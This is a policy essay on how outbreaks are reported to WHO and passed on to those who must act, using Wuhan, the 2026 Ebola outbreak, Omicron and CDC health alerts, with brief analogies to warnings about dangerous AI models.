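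Under Article 10, WHO must ask a country to verify a reported event that may be an international emergency. The country then has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request, and to supply whatever public health information it has. Unlike the 24 hours for notifying, this period starts with WHO's request, so the country must respond even if it hasn't finished assessing the event. Hamblion puts 66% of the replies in 2022 at "24-48hrs". Whether that means within 48 hours or between 24 and 48, at least a third of the replies missed the deadline.

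Article 1 of the Regulations defines "verification" as a country providing information to WHO that confirms the status of an event on its territory, so in law WHO verifies an outbreak by obtaining the government's confirmation. WHO must offer to help assess the danger, and it may propose sending a team, but it has no right to enter the country, examine patients or take samples. A downloadable AI model is easier to check, because a testing institute with enough computing power can examine the weights itself, whatever the developer or its government says about them.

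### What WHO may tell everyone else

Article 11 begins by requiring WHO to send all parties, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a risk. WHO does this mainly through the Event Information Site, a secure website for focal points. The affected country's focal point sees each entry before WHO posts it, to check its accuracy.

Information that a government has volunteered gets more protection. If a country has notified an event, consulted WHO about an uncertain one or reported a danger abroad, WHO generally may not circulate what it learned until one of several things is true:

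- the Director-General has declared an international emergency;
- WHO has confirmed that the infection or contamination is spreading across borders;
- control measures are unlikely to work, or the country lacks the means to carry them out;
- the movement of travellers or goods calls for international controls at once.

WHO must also consult the country before it shares the information. The list of protected information does not include reports that WHO finds itself. A government that reports an event before WHO finds it therefore gets some say over who else is told, which is a sensible reward for openness.

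WHO may publish protected information after making it available to other countries, if news of the event is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account. It usually does so in a bulletin called *Disease Outbreak News*. Hamblion estimates that 10 to 50 people help produce and clear each bulletin.

If a government turns down WHO's offer of help, Article 10.4 allows WHO to share what it has with other countries when the danger is large enough, "taking into account the views" of the government that refused. The 2005 text said WHO "may" do this, and the 2024 amendments changed the word to "should". The United States had wanted to require WHO to share the information if the government did not accept the offer within 48 hours. The amended provision still applies only when a government refuses, and Article 10 has no further step for a government that responds a little late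 and incompletely.

### Wuhan: from the leaked notices to the first alert

By late December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people in central China, had patients with a pneumonia that doctors could not explain. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about cases linked to the Huanan seafood market. The notices leaked online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology for US lawmakers. Also on 30 December, medical workers, including an eye doctor named Li Wenliang, discussed the cases in chat groups. Police reprimanded Li on 3 January for spreading rumours.

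WHO learned of the outbreak in two ways on 31 December. Its headquarters in Geneva saw, on ProMED, a machine translation of a Chinese media report. Its office in China found a press release on the Wuhan commission's website, according to Channels TV's *Ten Key Moments in WHO's Covid-19 Response* (2021). The release was the commission's first public statement and reported 27 cases. Neither the media report nor the press release was a notification under Article 6. WHO obscured this in its first bulletin by writing that its China office "was informed" of the cases, and for months many people believed that China had reported the outbreak itself.

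WHO headquarters in Geneva told its China office to request verification. WHO says it sent the request to the Chinese authorities on 1 January, the day officials in Wuhan closed the market. WHO's representative in Beijing repeated the request in writing on 2 January and offered help. Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January, about a day after the Article 10 deadline if it is counted from the first request. They reported 44 patients, 11 of them severely ill.

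WHO mentioned the cluster on Twitter on 4 January. On 5 January it posted a fuller account on the secure site for governments, where every focal point in the world could read it, and published its first bulletin. This was five days after the machine-translated news item, which is reasonably fast for an unidentified illness with no reported deaths, thanks largely to the leak and ProMED. The content was weaker, because WHO passed on the Chinese investigators' finding that there was no evidence of significant spread between people without any independent means of checking it.

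### The genome and the divided committee

On 9 January China announced that the cause was a new coronavirus. Chinese laboratories had sequenced its genome about a week earlier, but the government had told laboratories not to publish findings without permission. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, had a complete sequence by 5 January. On 11 January Edward Holmes, a colleague in Australia, posted it on an open website with Zhang's agreement. The Chinese authorities had shared sequences through official channels by the next day.

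The genome was probably the most useful information released that month, because laboratories could use it to design a test without a sample of the virus. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. Under Article 6, countries are to provide laboratory results "where possible", but the article does not mention genetic sequences, even after the 2024 amendments.

It took longer to settle whether people could infect one another. On 14 January WHO repeated on Twitter that preliminary Chinese investigations had found no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission, although one of its own experts told reporters that limited spread was possible. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, a prominent Chinese physician, confirmed such transmission on state television. According to WHO's timeline, staff from its China and regional offices briefly visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January. In a statement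 on 22 January, they reported evidence of human-to-human transmission but called for more investigation into its extent.

An Emergency Committee of outside experts met on 22 and 23 January to advise the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, on whether this was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The members split almost evenly. Those against declaring one thought it was too early because there were few cases abroad. Tedros did not declare an emergency, and on 23 January China closed off Wuhan. Tedros flew to Beijing and met President Xi Jinping on 28 January. The committee met again on 30 January and favoured a declaration, which Tedros made the same day. By then, 18 countries outside China had a total of 98 cases.

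### The Independent Panel and the defence

In 2020 WHO's members called for an impartial review of the response. This led to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia. The panel drew up a chronology and compared each action with what the Regulations required. In January 2021 it found "potential for early signs to have been acted on more rapidly", as Protothema's *Independent Panel says WHO and China failed to act fast* (2021) reported.

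The Panel's main report followed that May. It judged that Tedros could have declared an emergency at the first committee meeting, eight days before he did. It thought WHO should have told countries to assume that the virus could pass between people, as respiratory viruses usually do, without waiting for proof. It also severely criticized the many governments that watched and waited in February 2020, after the emergency had been declared. Much of its criticism concerned the Regulations themselves, which it considered too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. It wanted WHO to have the power to publish information about possible pandemics without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice, but the 2024 amendments granted neither power.

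China argued that it had acted decisively on incomplete knowledge. It said it had told WHO about the cluster within days, identified a new virus, shared the genome and shut down a large city at great cost. WHO's emergencies chief, Michael Ryan, argued that countries had a day or two to answer a request and that China had answered. Tedros pointed out that he had declared the emergency when there were fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China.

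Parts of China's account are persuasive. The late reply caused a delay of perhaps a day, and an alarm on 22 January might have changed little, given how many governments ignored the one on 30 January. The account is much weaker on the genome, which China's laboratories held for about a week, and on transmission between people, about which other countries had no clear answer until 20 January. The deadlines in Article 10 don't address either failure well, because China could reply to WHO and still leave out the most important information.

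WHO's public praise for China during these weeks did the organization lasting damage. Recordings of internal meetings, later obtained by journalists, show officials complaining that they were getting too little information. They seem to have judged that a public quarrel would get them even less. They may have been right, but other governments heard the praise without knowing about the officials' complaints.

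### One alarm, and then a higher one

Under Article 12, only the Director-General can declare an emergency. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. The Director-General weighs the affected country's information, the Annex 2 flowchart, the scientific evidence, the Emergency Committee's advice, and the risks that the event will harm health, spread or disrupt traffic. The affected country must be consulted but cannot veto the decision. If it still disagrees after 48 hours, the question goes to the committee, and the Director-General then makes the final decision.

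A declaration allows WHO to issue non-binding temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or keeping borders open. The effect of a declaration is mainly political, which is one reason committees have been wary of making one.

The common objection is that WHO can only declare an emergency or not declare one. Hamblion counts 4,861 acute events reported to WHO between 2007 and 2022, and seven declared emergencies (PHEICs). All the other events had the same formal status, from a contained food scare to an outbreak one step short of a PHEIC. The committee that split over Wuhan made the same complaint and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. WHO grades risks internally from low to very high in rapid risk assessments, but Hamblion says these are not public, though they may be shared among governments.

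In 2024, countries amended the Regulations to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The disease must have spread widely in several countries or be at high risk of it. It must be overwhelming health systems, or threatening to, and causing or threatening serious social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies. Negotiators rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC but still need WHO's recommendations.

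This seems the wrong way round for early warning. By the time an outbreak meets the conditions for a pandemic emergency, most governments will already know about it. An early action alert would have suited Wuhan on 23 January, when the committee was evenly split on whether the evidence was sufficient. Experts could easily be just as divided over a finding about an AI model after a first round of tests. A lower alert level has possible drawbacks, since governments might close their borders at any official alert and a divided committee could always settle on the milder option. But the present rule has a similar defect, because a committee that can't agree on the full alarm issues no alert at all.

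### Ebola in 2026: a faster alarm

A 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) is a test of whether WHO's checking of unofficial reports has improved. According to WHO's rapid risk assessment (2026), its office in the country found social media reports on 5 May of unusual illness and deaths in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area in the north-east where four health workers had died within four days. A rapid response team investigated on 13 May. The next day the national authorities told WHO that eight of 20 samples had tested positive for an Ebola-type virus, and sequencing then identified it as the rare Bundibugyo species.

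Tedros declared an emergency early on 17 May, after consulting the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda, where an infected traveller had died. Three days later, he said he was the first Director-General to declare one before convening an Emergency Committee (WHO, 2026). The wording of Article 12 already seemed to allow this. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. At the time of its first bulletin on the outbreak, WHO (2026) was still following up with both countries' focal points to get the official notification.

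In the DRC, the alarm came 12 days after WHO's first signal, compared with 30 days for Wuhan. But it took ten days from the first signal to announce a cause in the DRC, while China announced one for Wuhan in nine, even though the Wuhan virus was new to science and Bundibugyo virus had already caused an outbreak in the DRC in 2012. WHO mentioned "delays in verification of initial signal by authorities" in its risk assessment.

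The delay arose partly because laboratory staff in Bunia, the provincial capital, used a standard Ebola test that cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. When samples came back negative, local authorities assumed that the illness was something else, Congolese officials told CFJC Today. Only laboratories in Kinshasa, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and in rebel-held Goma could run the right test. In Uganda, where a capable laboratory was nearby, officials detected and reported the imported case on the same day, 14 May, according to *Interval timeliness for World Health Organization 7-1-7 response target* (2026). Japan's first test of GLM-5.3 missed a real ability, much as the test in Bunia missed the virus.

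Mukesh Kapila (2026) is more critical in *DRC's Ebola Lessons*, arguing that a cluster of deaths among health workers is the classic sign of a haemorrhagic fever, because malaria and typhoid mostly kill patients rather than the people treating them. On this view, the alert of 5 May should have alarmed WHO headquarters in Geneva at once, before any laboratory result. Kapila has the benefit of hindsight, but the sign was already well known, and a warning system could act on it provisionally while samples are on their way to the laboratory.

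Much more time had passed before WHO heard anything. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) cites a Red Cross report that a series of deaths had frightened people around Mongbwalu since 30 March. American researchers considered it plausible that the virus first passed from an animal to a person in mid to late February, and WHO's regional director later said that genetic evidence also pointed to February. Health workers had mistaken several early infections for more common diseases. Scanning the news had therefore saved little time compared with the perhaps ten weeks the virus had already been spreading. By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Fighting in the region and the lack of an approved vaccine, neither of which a declaration could have fixed, help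 explain the toll.

Earlier signs of the outbreak may also have appeared elsewhere in the region. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, found four previous reports of illness resembling haemorrhagic fever. Each time investigators went out, the first tests were negative, and nobody publicly reported a cause or closed the case. The four reports may have been unrelated to Bundibugyo virus. On 22 May, WHO recommended that the DRC and Uganda keep a register of every such alert, with the status of its investigation, and investigate each new one within 24 hours.

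## What notifying cost South Africa: the Omicron variant, November 2021

WHO staff learned of the outbreaks in Wuhan and Mongbwalu online, but South Africa and Botswana reported Omicron, a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus, to WHO after their own scientists discovered it. Both governments did more or less what the Regulations require, and within a week dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that expects this kind of treatment has a reason not to report what it finds, whether that is a virus or a dangerous AI model.

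### From an odd test result to a named variant

In mid-November 2021, COVID-19 cases began to rise in Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg and Pretoria, after several quiet weeks. A widely used test looks for several of the virus's genes, and on 15 November a private laboratory noticed that the test was failing to detect one of them, the S gene, in more of the positive samples. The earlier Alpha variant had caused the same failure but was rare in South Africa, so scientists gave these samples priority for sequencing (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022, *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa*).

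On 19 November the scientists found that the first eight samples all belonged to a new lineage. They then found it in 29 of 32 routine samples from across Gauteng, so it was already widespread. In Botswana, a laboratory doing its weekly sequencing had found the same unusual mutations in samples from four foreign visitors on a diplomatic mission. The laboratory told the health ministry on 22 November and posted the genomes on GISAID, a shared database of virus sequences, the next day.

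South Africa notified WHO on 24 November, according to *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations*. That was five days after the first South African sequences, though the 24-hour limit for notifying WHO starts only when a country finishes its assessment. On 26 November WHO classed the lineage as a variant of concern and named it Omicron.

### How fast the borders closed

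Britain stopped flights from South Africa and several of its neighbours within hours of the announcement, and the United States and the European Union soon followed, according to The Economist's *The Omicron variant and travel bans are hurting southern Africa*. Canada imposed travel restrictions on the day WHO named the variant. By 1 December WHO had counted 56 countries with travel restrictions, as Health Policy Watch's *Omicron Travel Bans Violate International Health Rules* reported.

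Britain's restrictions came to cover 11 southern African countries. When Britain announced them, the GISAID database held Omicron sequences from only four countries worldwide, according to Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*. At least seven of the 11 therefore had no published sequence of their own and were listed because of their location. Meanwhile, Belgium had found the variant in a traveller who had come from Egypt and had no known link to southern Africa. Viana and colleagues caution that their data do not show that Omicron originated in Gauteng, and it may have been noticed there first because people there were looking for it.

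President Cyril Ramaphosa complained that other countries had "punished" South Africa for something it had "disclosed very transparently", Africa Defense Forum reported. Britain had already imposed a travel ban after South African scientists reported the Beta variant in December 2020. That ban lasted 291 days, and Britain lifted it only in October 2021, in time for South Africa's summer tourist season.

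### Cancelled holidays and missing chemicals

Two trade bodies surveyed more than 600 South African tourism and hospitality businesses in the first days of the travel bans. The businesses reported over $63 million in cancelled bookings and expected to lose 78% of their normal trade from December to March if the bans stayed in place. Harrisberg (2021) gave a similar figure for the cancellations, at least one billion rand. The head of Cape Town's tourism office estimated that the city alone was losing $15 million a day.

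These early figures come from an industry that wanted the bans lifted, and they aren't very consistent with each other. Britain ended its restrictions on 15 December and Canada on 18 December, earlier than the forecast for the whole season had assumed. Some tourists would also have stayed away because infections were soaring, even if flights had continued. The total loss is therefore uncertain, but it was clearly large for a country where more than a third of adults were out of work.

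The bans also disrupted laboratory supplies. Mia Malan reported in Bhekisisa, a South African health news site, that Tulio de Oliveira, who led the team that identified Omicron, was running out of the chemical reagents needed for sequencing. Much air freight travels in the holds of passenger planes, so a ban on travellers can unintentionally block supplies. Article 46 of the Regulations requires countries to ease the transport of reagents and diagnostic materials, according to Resolve to Save Lives' table of duties. The shortage came when other governments most needed to know how quickly Omicron spread and whether vaccines still worked against it.

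### What Article 43 allows

WHO advised against the travel bans, saying on 30 November that blanket bans would not prevent the variant from spreading internationally. It did suggest that people at high risk postpone travel to affected areas. In January 2022 its Emergency Committee, in a statement reproduced in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *IHR Emergency Committee* (2022), called on countries to lift or ease their bans and cited Omicron as proof that such bans did not work.

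Article 43 lets a country adopt stricter measures than WHO recommends, but the country must base its decision on scientific principles and the available evidence, or on whatever information there is when evidence is thin. It may not restrict traffic more than a reasonably available alternative that would protect people equally well. If it refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must tell WHO and explain its public health reasons within 48 hours of starting, unless WHO has already recommended the measure. It must also review the measure within three months.

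WHO shares those reasons with other countries and can ask the government to reconsider. An affected country can ask for talks, which the Director-General may help arrange under the 2024 amendments. A government that ignores all these steps faces no penalty.

It is less clear than critics claimed that the Omicron bans broke the rules. On 26 November nobody knew how dangerous the variant was, and Article 43 leaves room for precaution. Bans on countries that had reported no cases are harder to defend, given that testing and quarantine were available instead. The complaint about procedure is stronger. Speaking for 47 African states, Botswana's ambassador in Geneva, Athaliah Molokomme, said that the countries restricting travel had not followed the required process for informing WHO and giving their reasons.

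### Restrictions in earlier emergencies

Other regions had faced similar restrictions before Omicron. For *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (2016), Rhymer and Speare searched government and travel websites and wrote to embassies in early 2015, and obtained usable information on 187 countries. Of these, 43 had banned foreigners arriving from places with widespread Ebola, against WHO's advice, and 15 more had imposed other substantial restrictions, such as compulsory quarantine, for a total of 31%. South Africa and Botswana were both among the 43.

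Grépin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The adoption of international travel measures*, found that over 60% of WHO's members had introduced some travel measure against COVID-19 before the emergency declaration of 30 January 2020, compared with 25–33% for the 2009 influenza pandemic and the West African Ebola outbreak. About half of WHO's members closed their borders completely at some point in 2020.

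Far fewer governments sent WHO their reasons. On 4 February 2020 Tedros said that 22 countries had reported restrictive measures, while the figure from Grépin and colleagues implies that more than 116 had adopted some kind of measure by then. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the larger one includes health screening and travel advice, which countries don't have to report. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many governments didn't file the required reports. Rhymer and Speare saw no clear consequences for countries that disregarded WHO's recommendations, and considered this a weakness of the Regulations.

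### Why a government might wait

The Regulations rest on a bargain in which countries report outbreaks early and others keep travel and trade restrictions to a minimum. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes how both sides broke it during COVID-19, when China was slow to report and 96 countries then introduced border measures by early April 2020. Countries had often broken the bargain under the older rules too. According to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, governments failed to report cholera, plague and yellow fever because they feared an excessive reaction.

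An example with invented numbers shows why the bargain is fragile. Suppose a country that notifies WHO today will lose 100 to bans. If it waits two weeks, there is an even chance that someone else reports the outbreak first, in which case the country loses the same 100 to bans and another 20 from damage to its reputation. Otherwise, the disease turns up in many countries at once, nobody singles this one out, and it loses nothing.

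| Cost to the country | Notify today | Wait two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| If someone else would report it first (50%) | 100 | 120 |
| If the disease would turn up in many countries (50%) | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 100 | 60 |

Waiting saves the country 40 on average. If the lost warning time would have been worth 300 to everyone else, waiting does far more harm than good, but other countries bear that harm. A developer faces a similar choice when its testers find something alarming, since it may expect restrictions if it reports the finding, like the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two Claude models.

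With these numbers, a reward of more than 40 for prompt notification would be enough to change the decision, and it would be small compared with the 300 at stake. Better detection by others would also be enough if it raised the chance of exposure above about 83%, because waiting would then cost more on average than notifying. Halving every ban would not be enough by itself, because notifying would then cost 50 and waiting only 35 on average.

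### How well the evidence fits

South Africa reported Omicron quickly even though it had been through a 291-day ban, but it had little chance of hiding the variant. Hong Kong had detected it in a traveller from South Africa at almost the same time, and Botswana's genomes were already public. This fits the example, in which notifying at once is also the better choice when exposure is close to certain. South Africa's scientists also had a habit of publishing, which probably mattered as much as any calculation by ministers. The likelihood of exposure also gives some hope for downloadable weights, which laboratories in any country can test.

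Meningitis is a better test because some countries could hide it. After a 1987 outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many of them, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries known to have the disease. Reporting cases could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for a country's own citizens. Countries gained a reason to report in 1996, when an international group led by WHO began supplying subsidised vaccine to those that could show their case counts had crossed an epidemic threshold.

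Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, tracked which of 54 African countries reported any meningitis to WHO between 1980 and 2002. After the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting fell by about five percentage points a year. Once vaccine supplies depended on reporting, it rose by about six points a year. The fall was much steeper outside the "meningitis belt", the band of countries with regular epidemics. Countries outside the belt could more plausibly claim to have no cases.

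The rise is better evidence than the fall. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports as a comparison, the fall shrank to about three points and was only marginally significant, but the rise remained. WHO introduced a standard way of reporting meningitis at about the same time, which may account for part of the rise. The researchers accept that their data can't prove cause.

Other studies show that incentives are only part of the problem. *Concealing Disease*, Catherine Worsnop's analysis of how promptly countries reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, found evidence that unwillingness to report contributes to delays. Field epidemiologists interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* said that reports within countries were held up by political pressure, but also by shortages of staff and diagnostic equipment. Rewards for reporting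 don't help when such shortages keep a country from detecting an outbreak.

### Did the bans buy time?

Governments defended the bans as a way to gain time for vaccination and research. The genetic evidence on Omicron mostly counts against that defence. Tsui and colleagues analysed more than 115,000 genomes and traced at least 6,455 separate arrivals of the variant in England. Six of the eight largest chains of infection had begun before the ban took effect on 26 November. While the ban was in force, other countries overtook South Africa as the source of new arrivals. The study was not designed to measure how many infections the ban prevented, so a small benefit remains possible.

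McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions*, judged Canada's Omicron travel ban largely ineffective. Before the ban, southern Africa accounted for only about 3% of the arrivals of the main Omicron lineage that led to local spread, and the United States, which the ban did not cover, became by far the largest source. *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions* found that Iraq's restrictions did not delay either Omicron or the earlier Delta variant.

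But McLaughlin and colleagues also found bans that seem to have worked. Canada suspended flights from India in April 2021, and within two weeks Delta introductions from India that led to local spread had fallen to a quarter of their previous rate. They estimate that a 17-day ban on flights from Britain in December 2020 delayed the peak of the Alpha wave by about a month. These estimates are upper bounds, because the researchers assumed that each infected traveller kept out by the ban would have started as many infections as those who got in. Even if the true effects were smaller, the results suggest that a ban can help if it starts while the variant is still concentrated in one place.

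Because travel bans sometimes work, the bargain is harder to keep. A government has a real reason to impose a ban in the first days of an outbreak, when it can't yet tell whether it is facing another Delta or another Omicron, and that makes it harder for WHO to talk governments out of bans. The case for similar bans is weaker for AI models with downloadable weights, because cutting off the developer's country would leave every existing copy in place.

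England's most useful gain probably came from the notification. It could respond within three weeks because South Africa and Botswana had told everyone what to look for. On 8 December the government brought back work-from-home guidance and required COVID passes at some indoor venues, and by the middle of the month it had sped up booster vaccinations for all adults.

### Anonymity, money and vaccines

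WHO has a limited power to keep its sources anonymous. This may help a doctor who fears the police, but it does little to protect a country, because other governments need to know where an outbreak is and can then ban travel from there. Anonymity might work better for AI, because although a warning about a model with published weights has to identify the model, defenders can act on it without knowing which country's laboratory discovered the problem.

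Compensation would address the loss directly. Many governments already pay farmers for poultry that officials cull because of bird flu, partly so that farmers will report sick birds. No equivalent exists between countries. The 2024 amendments created a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to find money for surveillance and other capacities, but it does not cover losses from travel bans. Administrators of a compensation fund would also have to estimate how much of a bad tourist season's losses a ban had caused. A fixed payment for prompt notification would avoid the need for that estimate, though it might fall well short of the damage.

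Guaranteed vaccines have the best record, because of the meningitis scheme. Countries have also bargained for them, as Indonesia did in the 2000s by withholding samples of H5N1 bird flu. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, is meant to turn such demands into a system. Its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing would have countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences quickly, in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Under the main text, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their output during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

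Countries can't sign the Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, which is unfinished. In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, and which pathogens count (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is the Assembly of May 2027, a year later than first planned (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

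Even a finished annex might not have changed much for South Africa. WHO would distribute the vaccines according to risk and need, so a country that reported early and lost its tourists would have no better claim than one that stayed silent. The meningitis scheme gave countries a stronger reason to report, because they had to report their cases to get the doses.

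## Getting an alert to those who must act: the CDC Health Alert Network and the EU system

A government that knows about an outbreak still has to tell the people who can act on it. Most of them work in hospitals, laboratories and county offices, and they can't see the confidential postings WHO makes for focal points. The United States uses a broadcast that can reach more than a million people. The European Union has a closed channel between health authorities, which are legally required to post alerts by a deadline.

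### How a message gets from CDC to a clinic

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, began building the Health Alert Network (HAN) in the late 1990s, when officials feared bioterrorism and many local health departments had poor communications. CDC's *Health Alert Network (HAN)* describes the network as the agency's primary method of sharing "cleared information" about urgent incidents. CDC's specialists on the disease usually write the text, and more senior officials approve it. The description doesn't name the official who gives final clearance or set a time limit for it. The British guidance on notifying WHO also sets no time limit for the ministry.

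CDC labels each message by type. Its older definitions, in CDC's *HAN Message Types*, told readers how quickly they might need to act:

| Type | Contents | Immediate action needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Health Alert | Vital, time-sensitive information about an incident | Yes |
| Health Advisory | Important information, with recommendations for officials, laboratories or clinicians | Perhaps not |
| Health Update | New information about an incident | Unlikely |
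| Info Service | General public health information | Unlikely |

CDC's current definitions leave out the last column. An Alert now "conveys the highest level of importance", an Advisory provides important information, and an Update provides updated information. Some state networks still use the older wording, as Nebraska DHHS's *Health Alert Network* does. The older wording seems better, since a doctor between patients mainly wants to know whether to do something today.

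CDC sends each message to state and local health departments and to anyone who has signed up for its emails. The states then pass it on. Nebraska, for example, emails and texts hospitals, laboratories, pharmacies, dentists, vets, nursing homes, tribal health centres and local health departments. In Texas, Fort Bend County's *Health Alerts* web page gives the title and opening line of recent CDC messages and a link to CDC's site.

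Authorised staff at federal, state or local level can start a message, according to Colorado's health department (CDPHE, 2018). A county that finds contaminated water can therefore warn its own doctors without waiting for CDC.

CDC says that HAN reaches more than one million recipients "directly and indirectly", and that most state programmes cover over 90% of their populations. The first figure includes people who receive forwarded copies, and neither figure measures how many clinicians or other recipients read the messages.

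### A warning ahead of the season: RSV, September 2023

Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) usually causes something like a cold, but it puts an estimated 58,000 to 80,000 American children under five in the hospital each year. Infections normally rise first in Florida and the rest of the Southeast, then spread north and west over the next two or three months.

On 5 September 2023, CDC issued advisory 498 because respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) was increasing in parts of the Southeast. Nationally, the share of laboratory tests that found the virus was still below 3%, the level that marks the start of the season. Florida had been above 3% since late July, and in Georgia weekly hospital admissions among young children had risen from 2 to 7 per 100,000 in two weeks. CDC was therefore warning most of the country before the season had reached it, just as a government might warn of a dangerous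 AI capability before anyone had used it. The warning was useful because doctors could prepare with two new vaccines for older adults and nirsevimab, a new antibody injection that protects infants.

The full text appears in the NYC Health Department's *2023 Health Advisory #20* (2023). It opens with a three-paragraph summary, followed by the data, numbered recommendations for clinicians, a shorter list for the public, and scientific references. CDC asked clinicians to give one dose of nirsevimab to every infant under eight months, and to children aged 8 to 19 months at high risk, once supplies arrived in early October. The dose was 50 mg for infants under 5 kg, 100 mg for heavier infants and 200 mg for the older group. CDC also asked them to discuss vaccination with patients aged 60 and over, and to consider testing high-risk patients who had symptoms.

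CDC was open about what it didn't know. It warned that the latest two weeks of data might be incomplete. It also reported that 6 of 38,177 people in the vaccine trials had developed inflammatory neurological conditions after vaccination, and that nobody knew whether the vaccines were responsible.

New York City reissued the advisory on 8 September under its own number. It added only a heading, a greeting and a sentence pointing doctors to earlier New York State alerts to CDC's text. A familiar sender may have persuaded more doctors to open the message, but the city didn't tell them when RSV was likely to reach New York or how to order nirsevimab there, which a local department is well placed to know. Taking three days to reissue the text was harmless because the virus was probably weeks away, but the same delay could do harm if the warning concerned a software flaw that attackers were about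 to exploit.

Part of the advice was soon out of date because nirsevimab ran short. On 23 October, CDC issued a new advisory asking clinicians to save the 100 mg doses for the infants at highest risk. A clinic still following the September advice would have kept offering the drug to every infant.

### Revising a warning: malaria, June to August 2023

CDC generally revises a HAN message by sending a new one with a new number. The 2023 malaria messages show how this works and where it can mislead.

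Nearly all malaria patients in the United States caught the disease abroad. On 26 June 2023 CDC issued advisory 494 because four people in Florida and one in Texas had caught it from local mosquitoes, the first such infections in the country since 2003. CDC asked clinicians to consider malaria in anyone with an unexplained fever, even if the patient had not travelled abroad, and particularly in people who had been in the affected areas. It asked them to test and treat patients promptly. It also asked hospitals to make sure they could get the right drugs, and health departments to investigate and report each case.

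Update 496 followed on 28 August and was addressed to clinicians, public health authorities and the public, according to Fort Bend County's *Health Alerts RSS*. The Florida total had risen to seven, but neither Florida nor Texas had reported any new local transmission since mid-July. Maryland, however, had reported a case with no link to the others. The Maryland patient had *Plasmodium falciparum*, the species responsible for most malaria deaths worldwide, whereas the earlier patients had *Plasmodium vivax*, which seldom kills.

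A doctor in Maryland thus had more reason to act on the August message than on the June one. But CDC had labelled the August message a Health Update, the type that by its older definition is unlikely to require immediate action. The label combines whether a message continues an earlier one with how urgent it is, so a busy reader who sorts messages by label could easily put this one aside. Giving each follow-up its own level of urgency would avoid the problem. Warnings about downloadable weights would also need separate urgency levels for follow-ups, because a new round of testing or fine-tuning can turn a mild finding into a serious one.

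### Do clinicians take the messages in?

CDC's figures cover only distribution. Revere, Nelson and colleagues (2011) reviewed the research in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Communications with Health Care Providers* and concluded that little was known about whether such messages worked. Several of them then helped run a randomised trial called REACH, and Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2016) reported its main results in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effectiveness of Traditional and Mobile Public Health Communications*.

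The researchers enrolled 848 doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants, pharmacists and vets in Montana and two counties in Washington State. They randomly assigned each person to receive public health messages by email, fax or text, or to receive none. Over 6 to 12 months they sent three or four messages at each site on real topics such as salmonella, tick-borne fever and opioid prescribing. Interviewers called everyone 5 to 10 days after each message and asked whether they remembered getting it and what it was about.

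The researchers deliberately allowed people who had not given a fax number into the fax group, because health departments' real contact lists have the same gaps. They then repeated the analysis without the people known to have had delivery problems.

| Group | Recalled the topic, everyone assigned | Recalled the topic, delivery problems excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 44.9% | 48.3% |
| Fax | 37.9% | 48.3% |
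| Text message | 37.3% | 38.9% |
| No message | 3.1% | – |

The messages had an effect, since very few people in the control group could name the topics. But even with email, people could not correctly recall the message within ten days in more than half of the interviews. Fax did worse than email mainly because more faxes failed to arrive.

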